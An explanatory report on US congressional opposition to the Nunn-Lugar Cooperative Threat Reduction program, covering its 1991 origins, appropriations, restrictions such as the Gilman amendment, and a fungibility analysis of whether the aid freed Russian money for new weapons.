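# Domestic political opposition to paying for the security of foreign states' weapons

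## What the United States paid for and how Congress controlled the money

The US Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program pays to secure and dismantle other states' weapons of mass destruction. Congress created it at the end of 1991, while the Soviet Union was breaking up. Many people still call it Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. Some members of Congress never accepted that American taxpayers should pay a recent enemy to look after its arsenal. They called the program foreign aid, or suspected that it freed Russian money for new weapons, and over the years they attached conditions, bans and reporting requirements to it.

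### Why the Soviet collapse raised the alarm

In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed, and by the end of December the Soviet Union no longer existed. It left behind about 27,000 long-range and short-range nuclear weapons, according to *With Courage and Persistence*, the Pentagon's official history of the program (Harahan 2014). Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan each had working nuclear forces on their territory. The Wilson Center's *Nonproliferation* reports that Ukraine alone had more than 1,900 warheads, which gave it the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. At first it was unclear who owned and commanded those warheads and who would guard them.

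In the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which included the new program, Congress listed three dangers. The weapons might be divided among the republics in a way that was neither safe nor stable. Somebody might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its parts. And weapons, parts or know-how might leave Soviet territory and help other countries build bombs. The Congressional Research Service's review *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* recounts that some members also worried that rogue commanders in the field might take control of the weapons in their charge.

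Theft was a realistic worry because the Soviet Union had never set up a comprehensive system for counting its nuclear material. It had relied on guards and remote sites to keep outsiders away, and on the Communist regime's control over society to deter insiders. Once the regime had fallen, staff had much less reason to fear stealing, and without a full inventory a loss might never be discovered. Staff also had a motive to steal, as Nunn and Lugar recall in their foreword to Harahan's history that a vast number of weapons scientists, engineers and soldiers faced going unpaid. It is harder to say how much material leaked. Reports of smugglers carrying nuclear material into Europe were frequent in the 1990s, but most of that material was not weapons-grade, and the reports did not identify the countries that wanted it.

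### Three kinds of work

The Defense Department sorted its projects into destruction and dismantlement, "chain of custody" (its name for secure transport and storage) and demilitarization.

Destruction took the most money, about $2.5 billion of the $4.3 billion in spending plans that the department had sent to Congress by May 2003. The work was often plain demolition. For example, Jim Reid, one of the program's officials, told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the Americans agreed to cut up seven bombers that Russian forces had left in Kazakhstan.

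Many CTR projects removed warheads, deactivated missiles and eliminated launch sites for weapons covered by START I, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Representative Duncan Hunter of California described the cut as roughly from 12,000 to 6,000 in the Congressional Record (1996), the official transcript of Congress's debates. The treaty did not settle who would pay for the cuts, and Hunter assumed that each country would pay for its own.

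Chain-of-custody work accounted for about $1.2 billion. Some of the first projects gave Russia bulletproof Kevlar blankets, secure canisters and improved rail cars to protect warheads on their way from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to storage and dismantlement sites in Russia. In a 1993 article in *The National Interest*, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Heather Wilson criticized how officials had chosen these modest purchases. She traced the list largely to cocktail-party talk with the Russian delegation and thought its purpose was to make some progress that Congress would tolerate. Later projects were much larger. At Mayak, near Chelyabinsk, the program helped build a storage facility for plutonium from dismantled warheads. The planned cost to the United States was $360 million by 2003, plus $15 million for the design.

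Demilitarization was the smallest group, at about $420 million, and the most controversial in Congress. Its best-known project was a pair of International Science and Technology Centers, in Moscow and Kiev. These gave scientists and engineers who had worked on weapons of mass destruction grants for peaceful research, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills abroad. Most members of Congress supported the centers, but many were much less enthusiastic about the rest of the group, which included money to convert arms factories to civilian production.

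### The path of the money

Before the program could spend any money, Congress had to pass one act authorizing it and setting its limits, and a separate act appropriating the funds. The 1991 law authorized the president to move up to $400 million from existing Defense Department accounts, but only "to the extent provided in an appropriations Act". It also barred him from taking money that the secretary of defense judged essential to the readiness of American forces, such as funds for training or for maintaining equipment at depots.

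The appropriators had their own worries. Representative John Murtha of Pennsylvania, speaking of the House subcommittee that handled defense money, recalled in the Congressional Record that it had put several hundred million dollars into a supplemental bill, along with very strict language on how to spend it, because members knew how the House felt. For its first two years the program drew entirely on transfers of this kind, and the U.S. Congress doubled the ceiling to $800 million for the second. Only in fiscal 1994 did it get a new appropriation of its own. (The American fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 1994 started in the autumn of 1993.)

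Once money was available and the president had certified that the recipient was committed to a list of conditions, the administration could fund particular projects, but it had to send Congress a report at least 15 days before obligating the money (legally committing it to a purpose). The 1991 law required the report to name the account the money would come from, the amount, and the activities it would pay for. A later version of the rule, in the United States Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010), also required the report to say which other agencies and what part of the American private sector would take part. Under both versions, congressional committees had 15 days to object, but the administration did not need their approval.

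No work could start in a recipient state until it had signed an umbrella agreement with the United States. The agreement set out the privileges and immunities of the Americans who would work there and the legal and customs rules for bringing in equipment. Russia signed in June 1992 and Belarus in October. Ukraine did not sign until October 1993, and Kazakhstan signed that December, two years after the law was passed.

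A project agreement then defined the project, the amount the United States would commit to it, and what each government had to do. For instance, an agreement on eliminating strategic arms in Russia came into force by 1993, and DVIDS reports that the program committed $100 million to that work. The 15-day notice generally went to Congress before the two governments had finished the project agreement, so the committees were often reviewing a plan whose details were still under negotiation.

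The money usually went to American companies. The 1991 law directed the administration to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible, and the Defense Department hired US firms to supply the equipment and do the work. Recipient states mostly got equipment, services and contractors' labor instead of cash. The program has kept using this method since the Soviet projects ended. GovCon Wire, a trade publication, describes a ten-year contract under which six companies, including Jacobs and Black & Veatch, compete for the program's task orders around the world.

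In July 1992, *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found no shortage of funds, but most of the first $400 million still had no specific project attached to it. After three years the two administrations had obligated $434 million and spent only around a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided. Authority to spend $329 million of it lapsed. The Congressional Research Service attributes the slow spending to the first Bush administration's view that the program was premature, long negotiations with new governments whose lines of authority were unclear, and the Pentagon's standard contracting procedures. In early 1994 the Defense Department set up a separate office to speed up the contracts, and the pace improved.

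The same steps explain why the program's accounts carry three different totals. "Notified" money is what the administration has told Congress it plans to use, "obligated" money is what it has legally committed, and "expended" money is what it has paid out. By May 2003 the totals were $4.27 billion notified, $3.51 billion obligated and $2.86 billion expended. Russia accounted for somewhat under two thirds of each, with $2.78 billion, $2.30 billion and $1.75 billion. These shares are approximate because the figures for the separate countries do not quite add up to the total. The gap between obligated and expended money could be very wide on a slow project. By the same date, the department had obligated $472 million for destroying Russian chemical weapons and paid out $240 million.

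### The House, the Senate and the yearly sums

Congress provided $400 million a year for fiscal 1992 through 1995. That was small compared with the cost of running the United States' own strategic offensive forces, which the Pentagon estimated in 1996 at roughly $8 billion a year. For fiscal 1996 the Clinton administration asked for $371 million. The House bill provided $200 million, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 104-450* (1996), and the final figure was $300 million.

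That report came from a conference committee, a group of House and Senate members that settles differences between the two chambers' versions of a bill. Such committees settled differences over the program almost every year. The table gives the later figures in millions of dollars, from the Congressional Research Service. The Senate figure for 2001 and both chambers' figures for 2004 are those of their armed services committees.

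| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 327.9 | 302.9 | 364.9 | 364.9 |
| 1998 | 382.2 | 284.7 | 382.2 | 382.2 |
| 1999 | 442.4 | 414.4 | 440.4 | 440.4 |
| 2000 | 475.5 | 444.1 | 475.5 | 475.5 |
| 2001 | 458.4 | 433.4 | 458.4 | 433.4 |
| 2002 | 403.0 | 403.0 | 403.0 | 403.0 |
| 2003 | 416.7 | 416.7 | 416.7 | 416.7 |
| 2004 | 450.8 | 450.8 | 450.8 | 450.8 |

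(For 2001 the same review also gives a final figure of $443.4 million in another place; $433.4 million is the amount in the conference report.)

These sums exclude the State and Energy Departments' own budgets for this work. From the mid-1990s the State Department took over the science centers, and the Energy Department took over much of the work on securing nuclear material. By 2012 the Defense, State and Energy Departments had together received more than $13 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

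Every year from 1997 to 2000, the House wanted to spend less than the Senate, and the conference committee settled on the Senate's total. The House had been less supportive since the program began in 1991, when the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 and the House adopted it only as part of a conference report, which members can accept or reject but not amend. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate was more supportive because the House had historically been less willing to support foreign assistance of any kind, and because the program's sponsors were in the Senate, where Nunn, Lugar and later Pete Domenici of New Mexico kept working for it.

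The House had more influence than the totals suggest, because it often cared more about what the money bought than about the amount. For fiscal 2000, the conference approved the Senate's full $475.5 million but adopted the House's ban on using any of it to build a chemical weapons destruction plant in Russia. The House committee had argued a year earlier that Russia's chemical weapons were more of an environmental problem than a threat to the United States. Congress kept the ban for fiscal 2001 and lifted it the year after.

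Congress steadily tightened its control over the money. For fiscal 1992 it did not tell the administration how to divide the $400 million. By fiscal 1995 it approved or rejected the request for each program area separately and demanded audits and multiyear plans. It also narrowed what the program could pay for. In 1993 it had allowed spending on environmental cleanup at former military bases and on housing for discharged officers, which the Clinton administration said it needed to persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their weapons. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, Congress barred the program from paying for officers' housing in fiscal 1996, extended the ban to cleanup, job retraining and the conversion of arms factories a year later, and made the bans permanent in fiscal 2000.

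The House debated the program at length on May 15, 1996, while considering the defense authorization bill for fiscal 1997. The main dispute was over an amendment by Gerald Solomon of New York, the chairman of the Rules Committee. It would have stopped new spending in Russia and Belarus until the president certified ten things about Russia's conduct. The House narrowly rejected it.

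## Whether the program was foreign aid or defense spending

In the 1996 debate Solomon called the program foreign aid, and its defenders answered that it was defense. The label mattered because many voters disliked foreign aid and because a 1990 budget agreement between Congress and the White House prohibited moving money among defense, domestic programs and international affairs. Members seldom said what makes a payment foreign aid, and they argued from four different tests: who benefits, who receives the cash, which budget the money comes from, and what work the money funds.

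Destroying a missile silo in Russia counts as defense by nearly every measure. The silo could have launched a missile at the United States, the Pentagon paid, and the money went to American contractors. The science centers are harder to classify. Their grants paid foreign scientists for civilian research, which looks like aid, but Americans were safer if weapons knowledge did not spread.

Even a program whose money goes to American sellers can be called foreign aid. In 1991 the first Bush administration guaranteed $4 billion in bank loans for the Soviet Union to buy American grain. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who chaired the subcommittee that handled foreign aid, called the loans foreign aid because he thought nobody really expected the Soviets to repay them. His remarks appear in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act*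 (1991).

Classifying the program by who benefits would count too much as defense spending. In the same debate, Senator David Boren of Oklahoma argued that food shipments were a national security matter, since a hungry winter could bring down the reformers in Moscow and leave hostile leaders in charge of 30,000 nuclear warheads. He may have been right about the danger, but if that makes food defense spending, very little help to a nuclear-armed country would count as aid. Classifying the program by which budget pays is circular, because the dispute is about which budget should pay. The nature of the work was the best guide to what Congress would accept, though an imperfect one.

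### The billion-dollar package

The argument began before the program existed. In late August 1991, soon after the Moscow coup failed, Representative Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed taking $1 billion from the $291 billion defense bill for humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union. He thought his plan respected the budget agreement because the aid could count as defense spending. "It is defense by different means," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. He reasoned that the threat during the Cold War had been a deliberate Soviet attack, but the bigger threat now was chaos in a country full of nuclear weapons.

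Defense Secretary Dick Cheney replied that the plan would violate the agreement. Bob Dole of Kansas, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it a dangerous "raid" on the defense budget. Dole accepted that the United States might send food if order in the Soviet Union was at risk. His main objection at this stage was to the source of the money, which he wanted to come from the $15 billion foreign aid budget. Aspin first used his slogan to argue for food shipments, and others later used it to defend the dismantling of missiles.

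By early November Aspin and Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had a broader plan. It allowed the president to use up to $1 billion of Pentagon money to distribute food and medicine, help dismantle weapons, convert military industry to civilian production, and retrain Soviet officers and weapons scientists. The two chairmen negotiated it secretly with Cheney, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and budget director Richard Darman. They then presented it to surprised colleagues who were settling the last details of the defense bill in conference, the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* reported.

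The package came at a bad time, because the country was in a recession and Democrats were attacking President Bush for traveling abroad while he blocked extra unemployment benefits at home. Walt Riker, press secretary to Republican Senator Dole, accused the Democrats of hypocrisy for offering "a golden parachute for Communist airmen" while they criticized the president over the jobless. Some Democrats also objected to the package. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut said that defense companies in his state had laid off thousands of people, and that it would be extremely hard to explain to those workers why the Soviet Union should get $1 billion. Dole and other Republican senators told Cheney that their party would vote against the whole defense bill if the package stayed in it.

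Two days before that warning, Harris Wofford, a Democrat, had won an upset victory in Pennsylvania's Senate election by stressing needs at home. The result made members of both parties more wary of spending abroad. Nunn said colleagues had told him they agreed with the plan, but that all their constituents wanted them to help Americans for a change. He and Aspin asked Bush for a public statement of support, but the administration would say only that it had "no objection". On November 13 Nunn took the package out of the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* described this as an embarrassing setback. Nunn protested that the best way to find money for schools and health care was to reduce the Soviet threat, so that the Pentagon would need less.

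### What changed in twelve days

On November 25 the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower plan. All eight opponents were Republicans. Dole was now a cosponsor, and Dodd and Wofford voted in favor.

The biggest change was in the work the proposal would fund. Senator Connie Mack of Florida, a Republican cosponsor, explained that the sponsors had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers. That left the destruction and safekeeping of weapons, which Mack called a legitimate aim of defense spending. The president would decide whether to spend any money, and would first have to certify that the Soviets met a list of conditions.

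The sponsors had also changed their approach. William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, recalled that the committee's Republicans had received the earlier version at the last moment and played very little part in drafting it. They had also suspected a trap, because Democrats could accuse Bush of doing too little if he used the $1 billion and it failed to solve the Soviet Union's problems, or of ignoring the crisis if he left it unspent. The new version had two dozen cosponsors from the start, and the parties agreed to a truce. Dole asked Democrats not to attack Bush for spending money the Senate had just approved, and Al Gore of Tennessee answered that such attacks would be unfair.

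Senators had heard more about the danger as well. Ted Stevens of Alaska described a visit by Soviet scientists, led by a deputy minister of atomic energy, who had made a compelling case that they needed technical and financial help to dismantle weapons. Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, cited warnings from the intelligence agencies about instability and the spread of weapons. It is hard to say how many votes any one factor changed. Nunn had argued mainly from the danger two weeks earlier and had not won enough support, so the smaller scope and the truce probably mattered more.

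The White House did little to promote the new version. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that the White House supported it, but during the debate the sponsors could tell their colleagues only that officials did not oppose it. Nunn complained that the Senate had acted with a "very inactive and inert White House".

Accounts of these events give three different sums. The Senate capped spending on the weapons work at $500 million, about a sixth of one percent of the defense budget. Later the same day it voted 87 to 7 to allow another $200 million for flying food and medicine to Soviet cities, and the newspaper reported the combined total of $700 million. The final law lowered the cap on the weapons work to $400 million.

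Humanitarian aid passed as a separate amendment. Its sponsors distinguished delivering aid from buying it, to keep the spending within defense. Nunn opposed using Pentagon money to buy food or medicine, which other programs covered, but he supported using it for transport and distribution, which the armed forces had recently carried out for Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. Jim Sasser of Tennessee, the chairman of the Budget Committee, worried about the budget agreement, because the Senate had earlier that year defeated several attempts to move defense money to domestic programs. Boren assured him that the amendment did not transfer money to a nondefense use. But Sasser was satisfied by the requirement that the president and Congress both declare an emergency, which put the spending outside the agreement's normal rules. That requirement would have been unnecessary if everyone had accepted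 that delivering food was defense.

Supporters publicly rejected the foreign aid label. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the chairman of the Appropriations Committee, said that he had mostly voted against foreign aid for years and probably would again. He wanted his constituents to understand that this measure was meant to protect the United States and help it sooner spend less on defense and more on its own infrastructure. Nunn immediately agreed that he did not consider it aid. Dole, however, welcomed the amendments as a turning point on "aid to the Soviet Union".

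### "Defense by other means"

After the emergency passed, Aspin's argument about food became the standard case for dismantling weapons. William Perry, secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997, often called the program "defense by other means", as the Congressional Research Service recounts. Supporters reasoned that defense spending is meant to reduce threats to the United States, and that having contractors cut up a missile eliminates a threat for much less than it costs to maintain forces to deter the missile's use. They concluded that the Pentagon should pay for dismantling weapons, as it already did for deterrence.

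The argument that the program was defense spending is strong when the money directly eliminates weapons, and it weakens with each added step between the spending and the weapon. A contract to destroy a silo removes the silo, but a grant to convert an arms factory to consumer goods reduces the threat only if the factory would otherwise have made weapons and its owners do not resume making them later. The argument also assumes that the missiles would have stayed in place without American help, which opponents disputed.

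In the House debate of May 1996, printed in full in the Congressional Record, Solomon called the program the "Nunn-Lugar Foreign Aid Program" and said that the defense budget was the last place for such money. Martin Hoke of Ohio said that supporters could "cloak it in all kinds of language" but that the program was foreign aid to Russia. Like Hunter, he assumed that each country should pay for its own treaty cuts. He saw the program as foreign aid because, he said, the United States was now paying for both countries' cuts and Russia could spend what it saved on something else.

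Lee Hamilton of Indiana, the senior Democrat on the International Relations Committee, answered that the program was an investment in America's own security, not foreign aid or a gift. He doubted that any other defense spending achieved more per dollar than directly dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. Patricia Schroeder of Colorado thought that opponents were pretending the program was a present to Russia, when it was a "carrot" offered to make the world a little safer. Nita Lowey of New York also rejected the term foreign aid and stressed that the money helped keep weapons away from terrorists. Ron Dellums of California, the senior Democrat on the committee that wrote the defense bill, argued that the money went to American firms to dismantle warheads that had recently been aimed at the United States.

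Each side judged the program by the test that favored it. Hoke could be right that the program saved Russia money and Hamilton right that it made Americans safer, because one payment can do both. Dellums's point about American firms addresses the fear that officials in Moscow would pocket the cash, but not Hoke's objection, since a government saves money when another country pays a contractor to do its work. The two sides disagreed about what Russia would have done without the help, and they could not settle that by classifying the program as aid or defense.

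Todd Tiahrt of Kansas raised a more awkward example. The United States had paid for the fuel of two Russian transport planes that carried about 150 soldiers to Fort Riley in his state. Their hosts showed them the latest American equipment, then took them by charter bus to Topeka to see an exhibition of the czars' treasures. When Tiahrt asked the Pentagon where the money had come from, he learned that some of it was from Nunn-Lugar. Congress had approved contacts between the two countries' officers, and the Defense Department argued that these helped to train the people who guarded weapons. Dellums called it a joke to weigh such a trip against the removal of 3,800 warheads from deployment. He was plainly right about the scale, but he did not explain how the museum visit improved anyone's security.

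### Drawing the line in law

While members argued over the label, Congress was deciding the matter in practice by restricting what the program could buy. Over fiscal 1996 and 1997 it banned spending on officers' housing, job retraining, environmental cleanup and the conversion of arms factories. Floyd Spence of South Carolina, the chairman of the House committee, said the bans would keep the money on "core" work such as destroying bombers, missiles and silos. They brought the program back close to the bargain of November 1991, when Nunn dropped retraining and conversion to win the vote. Congress had restored conversion a year after that vote.

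Housing caused the most resentment because the comparison was easy to make. Some members suggested that the money could house American veterans who could not afford homes. Solomon complained in 1996 that American help was freeing Russian money for officers' homes "while we are not taking care of our own American military personnel". He praised the bill for increasing spending on military housing by 4.5 percent but said that the troops needed a lot more. By then the program itself was banned from building homes for Russian officers, so his complaint applied only to money that Russia saved elsewhere. Dellums sharply pointed out the ban to Christopher Cox of California, who had listed housing among the program's uses, and told him to read page 362 of the bill.

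Perry had defended the housing as a step in disarmament. Several former Soviet republics legally prohibited disbanding a military unit unless its retiring officers had civilian homes, and these countries were severely short of housing. Without new homes, the missile units and their missiles would stay in place. Perry made a similar case for cleanup. Ukraine and Belarus said the Soviet Union had badly damaged the land where it built missile bases, and they wanted help cleaning it up as part of closing the bases.

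This is the best argument against judging a project only by the kind of work it involves. If a country will not disband a missile unit until its officers have apartments, the apartments are part of the cost of removing the missiles. But the argument covers only cases where such a law actually prevented a unit from being disbanded, and a critic could reply that a government can change its own laws. The argument also became less urgent, because by May 1996 Kazakhstan had no nuclear weapons left and the Pentagon expected Ukraine and Belarus to give up their last ones that year. Many members were unconvinced anyway, and the comparison with American veterans did not depend on whether Perry was right about the law.

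Defense conversion had a weaker record. In 1995 the General Accounting Office found that most of the program's conversion projects involved dormant plants that had once made items for weapons of mass destruction, so the projects were not reducing current production. The Clinton administration replied that Russia might otherwise reopen those plants to rearm or to sell advanced weapons abroad. It also said the aim had always been to attract American investors, since the program could never convert the whole industry. Critics thought the money would subsidize Russian arms makers. Some wanted to spend it on converting defense plants in the United States instead, which echoed Dodd's worry about laid-off workers in Connecticut. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, grouped conversion with officers' housing as projects that did little, if anything, to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

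### The Gilman amendment

The dispute over conversion tested whether opponents cared mainly about which budget the money came from. Congress had set up the Defense Enterprise Fund in fiscal 1994 to finance joint ventures between American companies and former Soviet arms makers. In 1995 the House committee in charge of defense told the Pentagon to seek money for the fund from the foreign aid accounts instead of the defense budget. The administration complied. For fiscal 1997 it moved the fund to the State Department and requested $20 million from the international affairs budget.

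Benjamin Gilman of New York, the Republican chairman of the International Relations Committee, then proposed an amendment to close that route too. It prohibited spending money from "this or any other Act" on defense conversion in the former Soviet Union. Gilman listed about ten other bodies that already promoted investment or privatization there, from the World Bank's finance arm to American enterprise funds. One estimate put the cost of converting Russia's arms industry alone at more than $150 billion over 12 to 15 years. Pentagon officials thought the fund needed at least $120 million to support itself, but the Defense Department had agreed to provide only $30 million, and Gilman said the fund had raised no private money.

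Hamilton replied that the fund had made seven investments and that each government dollar had brought in six from outside. Both men could be right if Gilman meant money paid into the fund and Hamilton meant partners' money in particular deals. One of those deals switched production from nuclear submarine parts to earthmovers, and another applied nuclear weapons expertise to killing insects in timber. Hamilton also warned that such a broad ban would hit programs nobody had mentioned. These included some of the science centers' work and more than $500 million in finance and insurance for conversion projects from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a government agency that supports American investors abroad. Dellums objected to the procedure, saying that Gilman's own committee could have called the secretary of defense to testify and then refused the money, but had not held a hearing.

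The House passed the amendment by 249 votes to 171, shortly after rejecting Solomon's by 220 to 202. Three Democrats, John Murtha, Ike Skelton of Missouri and Gene Taylor of Mississippi, had spoken against Solomon's amendment because it would endanger the dismantling of weapons, but they voted for Gilman's. They were evidently willing to pay to destroy missiles but not to convert the factories that made them, even from the foreign aid budget. In 1991 Dole had wanted Soviet food aid to come from that budget. Five years later, moving factory conversion into the same budget did not save its funding.

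The ban seems to have ended up narrower than Gilman wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service, it limited only the program's own money, and existing projects with private backing or money from the Defense Enterprise Fund could continue. When Congress made the bans permanent in fiscal 2000, it also barred the program from destroying conventional weapons, because the conferees wanted the program to deal only with weapons of mass destruction. The Pentagon could still pay to cut up a bomber built to carry nuclear weapons, but not one meant for conventional bombs.

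## Whether the help freed Russian money for new weapons

Hoke complained that Russia could spend its savings elsewhere, an objection that applies whether the program counts as aid or as defense. Other critics said the savings were going into new weapons. The argument depends on fungibility, meaning that help given for one purpose can free the recipient's own money for another. It is hard to judge because nobody could observe what Russia would have done without the help.

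In the House debate of May 1996, Hoke told his colleagues that "money is fungible", according to the Congressional Record. Solomon complained that the United States was paying Russia to dismantle old missiles while Russia was "modernizing and building up other nuclear missiles". Henry Hyde of Illinois, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, said he did not want to vote for Solomon's amendment, because anything that reduced the nuclear threat deserved support. But he had learned that Russia had test-launched a new intercontinental missile to replace the SS-18s, the heavy land-based missiles that the program was helping to destroy. He concluded that American money was helping Russia to "sweep away the old stuff, the garbage" and freeing Russian money for a new threat.

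The Cato Institute used this argument to call for closing the program. It accepted that the program had addressed a pressing danger in 1991, but thought that the urgency had passed and that the program had become a Pentagon bureaucracy and achieved very little. It also argued that the funds had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for modernization and for the war in Chechnya, the separatist region that Russian troops had entered in December 1994. It urged Congress to end the funding before the money financed a greater threat.

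Cato complained both that the program had accomplished little and that it freed Russian money for new weapons, and these complaints are hard to reconcile. Help can free money only once it arrives, so a program that had done little could not have freed much. Cato partly conceded this when it called the lack of accomplishment a possible blessing.

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Without American help, Russia would have paid for the work itself.
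2. The help replaced that Russian spending instead of adding to it.
3. Russia spent the money it saved on new weapons.
4. The harm from those weapons outweighed what the United States gained from the help.

In 1996 the critics spent most of their time listing Russia's new weapons. Russia could have built these weapons without saving any money on dismantling old ones, so the list matters only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the dismantling itself.

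### How much money help can free

Suppose the United States provides a state with dismantling work worth 60. Call the help H, and let P stand for what the state would have spent on the same work by itself. The state cannot save money that it never meant to spend, so the money freed, F, cannot exceed P. Nor can the state save more than the help replaces, so F cannot exceed H. The most that the help can free is therefore the smaller of the two:

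F ≤ min(H, P)

The table applies this to three states that each receive help of 60.

| Planned spending without help | Most that the help can free | Total work done if the state frees that much | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If the United States gives 60 to a state that planned to spend 100 on dismantling weapons, the state can cut its own spending to 40 and still get all the work done. It then has 60 to spend on anything it likes, and the United States has bought no extra dismantling. If the state had planned to spend only 20, it can save that 20, but the other 40 of aid pays for work that would not have happened. If it had planned to spend nothing, it saves nothing, and all 60 pays for extra work.

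These are upper limits. A state might keep up its own spending, in which case all 60 goes to extra work. It might spend more than planned if the donor insists on a contribution. Additionality is the share of assisted work that the state would not have done without the help. If each state frees as much as it can, additionality is zero in the top row of the table, two thirds in the middle row and 100 percent in the bottom row.

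A state may also spend freed money on things other than weapons. If it puts half of its savings into new missiles, missile spending rises by 30, 10 and nothing in the three cases. Solomon complained about officers' homes as well as missiles, and Gilman worried that the help was covering part of the cost of the war in Chechnya. Russia could have spent the freed money on any of these, but it could spend each ruble only once, and it also had many civilian expenses.

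The formula implies that any money the help frees bought no extra work, so the harm is greatest where the gain is smallest. The fungibility argument is therefore very strong against some projects and very weak against others, and it makes little sense to accept or reject it for the program as a whole.

The program's budget may well overstate what Russia saved, because the program preferred American suppliers, who could charge more than Russian ones. If an American contractor charges twice what a Russian shipyard would have charged for the same job, Russia saves at most half of what the program spends on it.

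### Help in kind

Supporters often replied, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, that the United States gave Russia no cash to divert. But if the 60 in the example came as bulldozers, a government that would otherwise have bought them could still keep its own money.

Some of the equipment was ordinary. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) listed cranes, welding tools, bulldozers and plasma cutters among the goods planned for Russia, and program officials acknowledged that Russia already had similar items.

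Giving help in kind rather than cash does lower the limit on what a recipient can save, though. A government that planned no dismantling and received 60 in cash could put all of it into missiles if nobody checked the spending, but it would save nothing if it instead received a contractor who cut up a submarine. The most a recipient can save from help in kind is the value of the help or the amount it had planned to spend on the same work, whichever is smaller.

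This protection works only while the equipment is used for its intended purpose, since a bulldozer can also dig a new silo. The agreements gave the United States the right to check how recipients were using the aid, but the Defense Department had not begun any audits by October 1994. It completed an audit of the rail car kits in Russia in May 1995, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995).

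Murtha gave a better reply. He told the House that if the Russians had to use other money, they "just would not demilitarize their nuclear weapons". In terms of the example, he thought Russia planned to spend nothing on dismantling. If he was right, the help freed no Russian money and all of it paid for extra dismantling. But he offered little evidence apart from Secretary Perry's assurances that the program was working, and for one important kind of work the evidence suggested he was wrong.

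### What Russia could do unaided

In October 1994 GAO concluded that Russia could make its START I cuts without American help. The Soviet Union and then Russia had been dismantling missiles and launchers under arms control treaties for decades at their own expense. Russia had to eliminate only about 200 more missiles and bombers, provided that Ukraine and Kazakhstan eliminated theirs and Belarus sent its missiles back to Russia. Russian officials said the country had already reached the treaty's three-year limits and was almost halfway to its seven-year limits. At that pace it would finish in five years.

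The Defense Department disputed this at first. It agreed that Russia could have met its obligations if the Soviet Union had stayed together, but said that the breakup had left equipment, material and skilled people in other countries. Later the program's officials conceded to the auditors that the help was not essential for START I, but argued that it would speed up the work, especially at the shipyards that took apart missile submarines.

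The Pentagon had Russian documents showing a dismantling schedule with American help, but no baseline showing the schedule without it. A year later GAO asked again how many weapons the American equipment had helped to eliminate, and officials answered that it might be impossible to determine. Without a baseline, neither the program's managers nor its critics could calculate how much American help had added to dismantling under the program's largest project in Russia.

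Solomon read the 1994 finding to the House and added that the Russians "have the money to do it". This was a fair inference, though it went further than the auditors, who had examined the pace of the work and not Russia's budget. Russia had eliminated more than 400 launchers by July 1994, and the first American dismantling equipment did not arrive until September, so Russia had evidently found the money to do that much unaided. By April 1995 it had met the START I limit on delivery vehicles, though not yet the one on warheads. On these weapons, Russia looked much more like the state that planned to spend 100 than like Murtha's state that planned to spend nothing.

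Some supporters accepted that Russia should keep paying for most of this work. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* valued American aid mainly as an incentive for Russia to meet its timetables. Such an incentive can be worthwhile even if it frees Russian money. Suppose Russia would have scrapped a missile in 2000, but American equipment lets it do so in 1997. Russia saves the cost of the work, and the United States faces the missile for three fewer years. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the total amount of work.

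Some evidence suggested that the help could save time. Russian officials told the auditors in 1995 that dismantling was straining their resources and that the worst bottleneck was moving and disposing of rocket fuel. Fuel problems had forced them to stop dismantling SS-18s in Kazakhstan for three months. The Defense Department expected its help to let Russia finish the cuts under START I and START II, which was not yet in force, by 2001, two years early. Without a baseline, this was only a forecast, but it was more defensible than the original claim that Russia could not comply at all.

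### Work that Russia was less likely to fund

The 1994 finding was narrower than Solomon implied. At the time, the program planned to commit about $484 million to projects in Russia, and only $130 million of that was for eliminating strategic arms. Russia's intentions for the rest of the work were quite different.

Destroying chemical weapons is the clearest case of work that Russia was unlikely to fund itself. Russia had declared a stockpile of 40,000 metric tons and lacked the technology to destroy it safely. American officials expected Russia to give the work a low priority because of the cost, which Russian estimates put at $5 billion to $10 billion. The Defense Department believed that Russia would probably not have begun serious planning without American help.

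Figures from 1995 illustrate the formula. GAO reported that in March of that year Russia created a separate line in its federal budget for destroying chemical weapons, worth about $21 million. The Pentagon was asking Congress for $104 million for the same purpose for fiscal 1996. If Russia would have spent $21 million a year on its own, American help on the scale requested could have freed at most that amount, and at least $83 million would have paid for extra work. The calculation is rough, because Russia already expected foreign help when it set its figure and might otherwise have chosen a different one. Even so, Russia was clearly not about to spend billions of dollars on the work without American help.

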